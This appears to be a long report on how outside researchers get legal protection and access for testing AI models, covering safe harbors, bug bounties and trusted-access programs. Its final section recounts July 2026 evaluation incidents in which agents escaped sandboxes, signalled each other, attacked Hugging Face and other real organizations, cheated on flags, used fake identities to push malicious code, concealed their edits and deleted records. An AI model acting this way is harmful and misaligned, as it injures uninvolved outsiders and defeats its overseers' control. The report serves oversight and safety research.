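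Because a company might accept only a few friendly institutions, the paper proposes that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, help choose the partners. Making institutions responsible for misuse could also lead a cautious university to refuse the most controversial projects, including some that the company would have tolerated.

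The alternative is for the company to keep control of access but submit to a fair appeals process. The paper sketches how this could work:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving the institution, the API key, the timetable and the forbidden topics that the tests will touch on.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, the company looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
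3. If there is one, the company checks whether it recognizes the institution, whether the flagged activity matches the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must then give its reasons to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who works to published criteria and a deadline such as 30 days.

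In return, the researcher must keep the work legal, tell the company about a flaw before publishing it, allow time for a fix, protect people's privacy and follow stricter rules for the most dangerous findings. A registered researcher must also keep to the registered plan.

This process would suit a doctoral student much better than an independent tester. Southen, the only suspended researcher whose case the paper describes, was working as an artist. He would probably have failed the check in the third step unless a recognized institution had vouched for him. A company that adopted this process would need some way for unaffiliated people to qualify, perhaps through a nonprofit that reviews their plans.

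Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre soon took the idea to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing comparable for AI safety research.

### Company promises in 2024 and since

The proposal came with a survey of seven companies' policies in early 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, so it is now useful mainly as a baseline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had partial legal safe harbors, mostly for traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Cohere allowed attacks on its model if the tester immediately reported any harmful output. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. The survey found some form of appeal against suspensions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, and none of the seven gave users a specific reason for each decision.

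An early draft of the proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety before the proposal was published. The proposal still describes which activities this covers as unclear.

Anthropic's promise was narrower. Until May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran a disclosure program on HackerOne for technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems. The program excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", though the company welcomed reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. Anthropic promised not to sue over good-faith research that followed the program's rules, but kept the right to decide what counted as good faith "in our sole determination".

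The researcher also had to comply with all applicable laws, a condition that remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A promise that depends on the test being legal gives limited reassurance to a researcher who is unsure whether the CFAA covers it. The copyright exemption for security research had a similar flaw until 2021.

The part of European law that Longpre and colleagues discuss gives outside testers little help. The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing, whether internal or external, in technical documentation. That requirement doesn't give outsiders the right to test a model, and it doesn't prevent a company from closing a tester's account.

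### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) made the most direct attempt to standardize these promises when it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and to take no legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

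The framework covers both attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, so researchers don't have to present every finding as a security flaw. Authorization also matters under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the law doesn't forbid accessing a computer with the owner's permission.

HackerOne's guidance is close to the 2024 proposal on who should judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne says a company should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and that if the two disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. It also says a company should not withdraw protection retroactively. But HackerOne provides no independent appeals body, so a researcher who loses the dispute may have nowhere to appeal.

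Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, while its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for new programs. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products a program covers, so researchers still need to check that the program includes the model they want to test.

The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but the record of Anthropic's retired disclosure program shows only the older safe harbor as active. Even with that safe harbor, the program's own text let Anthropic make the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. Researchers should therefore read a program's full rules and not just look for a badge.

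The protections differ mainly in which of the three risks they address:

| Protection | Federal prosecution | Lawsuit by the company | Account suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Covers security research and most breaches of contract terms | No effect | No effect |
| Anthropic's retired program | No direct effect | Covered security research that Anthropic judged to be in good faith | No promise |
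| HackerOne's AI framework | Indirect help, by authorizing the work | Covers good-faith AI research | Limited exemptions from terms of service |
| The 2024 proposal | No direct effect | Would cover good-faith research on any flaw | Would protect researchers through outside approval or appeals |

### Payments for finding flaws

Companies also authorize some testing through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

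Jailbreaks mostly fall under separate, more restricted programs. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading account bans. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, and OpenAI directs people who want to test for those to occasional private campaigns.

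In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of those campaigns, its biology bounty, into a standing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a participant must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of the company's biosafety test questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Anthropic has made similar changes. An earlier invitation-only bounty paid up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. When the company re-released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it opened a HackerOne program where security researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review.

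Some contests give people another authorized way to attack models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies, as Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

A bounty suits a researcher whose question matches the company's. The researcher gets permission and money, and the company hears about the flaw first. It suits a critic less well, because the company chooses the topics and often the participants, and a nondisclosure agreement can limit what participants publish. OpenAI's biology program, for example, does not cover a study of whether a model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients.

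### When to tell the company, and when to tell everyone

Nearly all of these protections depend on responsible disclosure. In ordinary software security, this usually means reporting a flaw privately, giving the company time to fix it, and then publishing. Longpre and colleagues found that people who tested AI models disagreed about whether to warn the company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they had used.

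Under Anthropic's retired program, researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until they received written notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing, but its rules set no deadline for it to agree. It did promise never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, which is useful because the same jailbreak may work on several models.

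A fixed waiting period before publication would be hard to set for jailbreaks. A company can often correct a programming error with an update, but a jailbreak may exploit a general ability of the model that takes a long time to protect. The method may still work if the researcher publishes it after 90 days, but the public may never learn of the problem if the researcher has to wait for a complete fix. As a compromise, the researcher could disclose the flaw's existence and seriousness by a fixed date and withhold the method for longer.

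That compromise requires some agreement on how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5, arguing that the outputs offered no meaningful help in causing harm, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. The company has since drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical. Anthropic bases the score on four questions:

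- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the method?

The company can raise the resulting level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. The score depends on the date of the assessment. A jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. It would score zero today because scanners already detect the flaw.

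Confidentiality also affects a flaw's rating, because a method gets no points for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since fewer attackers have the method. It is less suitable for judging how well the company built its safeguards, because secrecy doesn't make them stronger. A researcher who agrees to stay silent could therefore help the company give the flaw a lower rating. An outside reviewer could avoid that problem by recording two scores, one with the method secret and one with it public.

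### Would criminals pose as researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor would protect people based on what they did. This is their reply to the most obvious objection, that criminals would claim to be researchers. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write ransomware and then attacks a hospital has broken the law and reported nothing to the company, so the protection would not apply.

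This answer is convincing for lawsuits. Ransomware gangs already risk prison, so the threat of a lawsuit for breaching a chatbot's terms is unlikely to deter them much further, but it can easily deter a graduate student who can't afford a lawyer. A company that gives up this threat therefore loses little protection against criminals and removes a real obstacle for honest researchers.

The answer is weaker for account suspensions because a suspension can prevent harm, while a lawsuit comes afterward. If someone is collecting instructions for making a pathogen, they will still have the instructions when a court rules a month later that they acted in bad faith. The proposal deals with this by having researchers register and institutions vouch for them. That would keep out most impostors, but not a real researcher with bad intentions or a thief using a researcher's stolen API key. The authors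 called for more evidence on the trade-off.

Companies could reduce the risk by not banning registered researchers for triggering safeguards. Companies would still run their classifiers on these researchers' requests and stop any agent that began to attack outside systems. They already have a simple way to recognize testers. Anthropic, for example, requires participants in its current bug bounty to use a HackerOne email address for test accounts and to label their requests with their HackerOne name.

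Such an arrangement would be enough for a study of whether safeguards work, since each blocked request is a result. But a researcher who needs the blocked answers to judge how much they would help an attacker has to ask the company for a reduced-safeguard model.

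## How do AI companies decide who gets a model with fewer safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic offer models with fewer safeguards through trusted access programs. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the company decides whether to give them access. Both have programs for security professionals and for life scientists. These programs suit people who want to use a model for work its filters would block, but offer much less to people who want to examine the model itself.

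### OpenAI's program for security work

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the reason for checking people as well as requests: a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. The security vendor Penligent summarized the three original routes:

- Individuals verified their identity online, which reduced the number of security tasks that the safeguards interrupted.
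- Companies requested the same kind of access for a team.
- Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program.

Everyone OpenAI admitted still had to follow its usage policies. The company continued to forbid stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorization.

In April, OpenAI added more tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could, for example, examine a compiled program for malware without the source code. Only customers in the highest tiers could use it, and they had to give further proof that they were defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that access might be limited under zero data retention, where the company doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers.

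Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. An example from May shows that the shift was only partial. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how models at three levels of access handled the same published software flaw. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the demonstration but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and tried it on a practice server. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable.

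OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Its main levels in late 2026 are these:

| Level | Who can apply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing; ordinary safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults applying for themselves, and organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations only | Fewer refusals on stronger models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
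| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations, with separate approval | Access to a more specialized security model |

An independent researcher therefore can't apply for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, no matter how good the project is. OpenAI allows occasional exceptions for individuals but offers no way to request one.

Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. The key makes it harder for a thief to use an approved account. After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay on until an administrator or user enables Daybreak, and some blocks remain even then. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell or share their access.

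### OpenAI's programs for biology

OpenAI has one biology program for its general models and another for institutions that already have service agreements with it. Researchers who need its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

The first program is open to organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organization's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. Approved work can include vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. The organization must also have controls against misuse by its staff, with a named person in charge of them, and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

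These terms put considerable legal risk on the customer. If someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms, the customer must cover certain resulting third-party claims, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. A university might accept that risk for a large vaccine project but hesitate for a doctoral student's six-month study.

The other program is for existing OpenAI customers, who ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the models may then give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge could help or harm people. They still block answers associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause legitimate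 researchers a lot of difficulty.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic began by choosing a limited group of security teams and makers of critical software as partners. In April 2026, it gave them a model called Claude Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing.

In June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Security partners received it without the cyber safeguards. A planned version for biologists would keep the cyber safeguards but remove those for biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered a switch to Opus.

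An answer from Opus is more useful to most people than a refusal, but it can mislead someone studying Fable 5. Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus, so a researcher testing it on those subjects would mostly have measured Opus. Anthropic tells users when a switch happens, so researchers can exclude those answers.

A US export order interrupted access to both models soon after their release. Version 5.1 then narrowed the public safeguards. Fable could now look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them. People using Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports that the latest biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. Narrower safeguards help more people than a larger access program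 can, because users benefit without having to apply.

At first, only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By version 5.2, in November, security professionals could apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. How much approval helps depends heavily on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a general test of scientific research and that Mythos 5.2, which attempted the tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted, scored 75.3%. But in Anthropic's earlier tests of offensive cyber tasks, Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress.

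The security program has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 people | Authorized break-in tests and writing attack code | Two weeks, but currently longer |
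| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 people | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live photo of themselves. Organizations give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, including background checks for the upper two tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists uses forbidden in every tier, such as extortion, election interference and causing physical damage.

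An independent researcher can apply through Defense Access to use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, with some cyber safeguards loosened. In this respect, Anthropic offers individuals more than OpenAI does. A researcher who needs to write attack code still has to belong to an approved organization.

### The programs compared

| | OpenAI: security | OpenAI: biology | Anthropic: security | Anthropic: life sciences |
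|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, working with the US government on the top tier | Anthropic, in a program developed with the US government |
| Published criteria | General factors, plus detailed account requirements for individuals | Conditions for organizations, but no scoring rules | Detailed evidence for each tier | Only a general description in announcements |
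| Time to a decision | Nothing published | Nothing published | Targets for two of three tiers | Nothing in announcements |
| Appeal | Support staff can't override a failed identity check | Nothing published | No appeal published, but applicants can reapply after seven days | Nothing in announcements |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes, with stored data by default | Yes, with data stored for 30 days by default |
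| Freedom to publish | No promise published | No promise published | Covers independent disclosure of software flaws, but no general promise | Nothing in announcements |

Anthropic's security program has the clearest entry rules. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent work document or client reference. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting organizations. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI publishes broader factors, such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity.

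The companies' rules on appeals are much more limited. OpenAI lets some people repeat a failed identity check, but its support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic gives approved users a form for reporting requests that its safeguards blocked by mistake, according to an email from the company that Fintable (2026) posted. The form helps an approved user whose malware analysis keeps stopping halfway, but not an applicant Anthropic has rejected. The 2024 safe harbor proposal called for much more, including independent review.

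Independent research depends even more on freedom to publish. OpenAI has encouraged participants to share their findings, and Anthropic lets approved users report software flaws independently. Neither guarantees that a researcher can publish an embarrassing result about the model and keep access. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business". That wording could allow OpenAI to suspend a researcher over bad publicity, though it may never have used the terms that way. A university lawyer would be wise to ask for a written right to publish before the research begins.

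### The track record so far

The companies have published few numbers on admissions. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which was a goal rather than a count of approved users. Anthropic said in June that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* put the expanded group at more than 200 companies and governments. SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic hadn't listed the new members, although several, including Tenable and Hitachi, had said they were taking part. The companies didn't say in these announcements how many applicants they had refused, so outsiders can't use them to calculate an admission rate.

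The largest result credited to restricted access is the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had helped find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, Outlook Respawn reported in June. Finding them has been easier than getting them fixed. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November. The discoveries are good evidence that defenders benefit from access to a strong model, but they don't show whether the vetting kept attackers out.

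OpenAI has reported fewer results that clearly come from its access program. It said Codex Security, a separate product that scans code, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws by April. In May, it said early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed high-severity flaws and promised to share details later.

Much of Anthropic's evidence on biology comes from its own research. The company had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets. Two outside organizations tested the designs and found that nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic describes as typical in the field. With results like these, biologists lose a lot when their access is delayed. In August, Anthropic told scientists that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development requests, and it had only just enrolled the first participants in its life-science program.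 Anthropic's grants for scientists don't solve this problem, because they don't cover nonpublic models.

Security researchers have complained about OpenAI's identity checks. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, described failing repeatedly despite being a certified bug bounty hunter who worked only on authorized targets. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told a rejected applicant that they could not retry or appeal. OpenAI has since allowed some retries.

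Some users have lost access after being approved. One reported losing it overnight on August 19, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026). Another, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, reported losing it in July because a paid plan had lapsed, and then couldn't get verified again. OpenAI later apologized for a verification error that removed access for some Daybreak Blue users. It asked them to reapply but didn't guarantee that they would regain it. It's unclear from these complaints how common the problem is, since people whose applications go smoothly have little reason to post.

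Some applicants have had a much easier time. AppSec Santa (2026) described a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But the service someone uses to access the model can matter as much as their qualifications. On the support forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude, a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* said that enterprise teams could join the program through Cursor but customers on individual plans could not.

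The companies' program rules and launch announcements don't include a count of people who gained access to a restricted model without approval, but that doesn't mean it has never happened. OpenAI's terms for biology customers require them to report such cases privately, but don't commit OpenAI to telling the public.

### Do the programs favor large firms?

Critics worry that AI companies now help decide which security businesses succeed. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also raised the possibility that those with access would build products that others couldn't match. AI companies also have a commercial interest in selective access, because it lets them sell their most powerful models while limiting who can use them.

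The early lists of participants partly support this charge. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participating organizations. Eight are banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and none is a university. But OpenAI also helped smaller firms, naming four smaller security companies as the first recipients from a $10 million fund for model use. Anthropic's early partners kept an advantage after the company introduced formal applications. Members of Project Glasswing could move to the top tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers faced a detailed review.

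Safety is a reasonable argument for starting with large organizations, because a flaw in a major bank or a widely used network product can affect millions of people, and such organizations usually have staff who can control who uses the model. But this way of choosing users may be unfair once access expands from the first 20 to the next 2,000. In April, OpenAI similarly argued that no company should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves, and it promised objective criteria and more automated checks. An automated decision can still be arbitrary if the applicant can't learn the reason for it, as the complaints about failed identity checks illustrate.

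An organization's location can matter as well as its size. Mythos 5.1 went first to US organizations, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A well-qualified researcher elsewhere may be delayed for reasons unrelated to the project.

The companies' best reply is that they can detect misuse and stop it. They run the models on their own servers or through cloud partners, monitor requests, and can withdraw access. Anthropic wants to keep data from use of its strongest models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. A university committee that approved a project could not monitor the researcher's later requests in the same way.

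This is a strong argument for letting companies monitor use and shut off access, but a much weaker one for letting them choose users on their own. Anthropic already shares that decision with the US government in its highest security tier. It has also designed a system in which large customers store the monitoring data themselves and, by default, their own staff do any human review. Outsiders could likewise help choose users while the company kept its automatic monitoring and power to stop an attack. The company would still need a way to object to an applicant whose past activity looked dangerous, but it could give its reasons to an outside reviewer.

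### Choosing who examines the model

The objection is more serious when the applicant wants to test the company's own claims. Neither security program lists research on the model's safeguards among its main uses. Daybreak permits tests only on systems that users own or have permission to test, so testing OpenAI's model would require OpenAI's permission. An approved researcher could run the model against a simulated network in a university laboratory, but would be wise to ask first whether measuring the model's abilities counts as defensive work.

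Evaluators usually get access through separate arrangements. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test the model's cyber abilities and safeguards. The program rules don't cover how an evaluator outside government can get the same access.

Evaluators chosen by a company can still report unwelcome results rather than simply approve the model. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. SecureBio also published its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals. But the company still controls who gets to test, for how long, and on which version.

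An evaluator also depends on employees who can explain what the company knows. This became a public issue on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute involved contact with METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced AI models. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

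OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

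These public statements don't show who was right. A company has good reason to withhold some information even from a trusted evaluator, such as details that would help a thief steal a model. Employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator without risking their jobs. A written agreement could list the subjects staff may discuss and name someone outside their management chain to settle disputes. Without such an agreement, an employee who knows of a troubling test result may find it safer to stay quiet, and the evaluator may never learn of it.

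## What went wrong when evaluators ran models with safeguards off?

Evaluators who have permission to run a model without its safeguards can still lose control of the test. In July 2026, OpenAI, AISI, Anthropic and the security-testing firm Irregular discovered that AI agents had acted against real companies and people during cyber evaluations. Each test had approval, but it didn't cover attacks on outsiders, who didn't know a test was under way. In OpenAI's case, the agents escaped containment by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. In the other cases, they used internet access that an evaluator had left open, on purpose or by mistake.

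### OpenAI's test reaches Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To show that it succeeded, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In early summer, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release.

OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and switched off the classifiers it uses for customers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it did this to estimate the models' maximum abilities. The test also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products, a program that reviews agents' actions, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI already ran those monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on this evaluation.

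The agents ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. OpenAI did not intend agents on different tasks to communicate with each other.

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two accounts from August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, describe the following sequence of events.

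- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.
- **July 4–5:** The agents' activity knocked out the internal service. Security staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it and took it offline.
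- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations after a partial fix. The agents were back on the internet the next day.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19–20:** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day it connected the intrusion to its own models and told Hugging Face.
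- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.

The people leading the July 5 response did not know the agents had been communicating, although the internal team had seen it in May and the June responders had found it again. OpenAI therefore treated the outage as a compromised server to repair. It did not yet understand that agents on separate tasks were helping each other get out.

OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. In the same operation, agents used accounts on four other services without permission. They also took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

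None of this improved the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they wrongly believed OpenAI's grading program would also check how they got it.

Some agents considered whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. One paused after reasoning that nobody had asked it to attack. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorization to continue. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. The models' training therefore gave some protection, but not reliably enough to replace a boundary.

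### AISI leaves the internet on

On July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI started a test to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, for the same reason as OpenAI, and gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

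AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed those networks and named several systems as off limits. But AISI did not tell the agents which actions on the internet were forbidden. Out-Law, a legal news service, lists this omission among five possible causes that AISI identified in its technical report.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the test, and AISI counted 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the one-in-five rate is a better guide to how often Mythos 5 acted outside the test at all than to how often it did something serious.

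That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

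AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. It also cut off AISI staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI says it learned of the incident on August 3, six days after AISI found it and one day before AISI published its account. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

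AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had new reasons to do so that week. On July 21, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion the same day. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but it was evidence that models would use unintended methods when they got stuck.

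### Irregular's real website

Irregular builds and runs cyber tests for several AI companies. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to break into a simulated network and find a flag as part of a fictional scenario. The models OpenAI supplied had reduced safeguards. According to their instructions, these models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

One target's invented name happened to match the domain of a real website. An OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used login credentials for it. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and paused the tests. When OpenAI described the case on August 4, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI said the affected parties had been notified.

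AISI had chosen to connect its agents to the internet, but Irregular's clients believed their models were isolated. An approver who read only the test plan would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, someone had to inspect the actual machines before the test began and check whether the invented company's name belonged to anyone.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. All six took place in Irregular's testing environment, where, as with OpenAI's models, the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. Anthropic attributed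 this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Anthropic had run the models without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally provides, but the models kept their safety training. Each of the three cases involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
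- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

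Anthropic began the review on July 23 and halted all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified the three cases by July 24 and notified Irregular and the organizations on July 27. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

The first count was too low. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set of transcripts its search had missed, including a fourth intrusion from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

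On July 30, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points.

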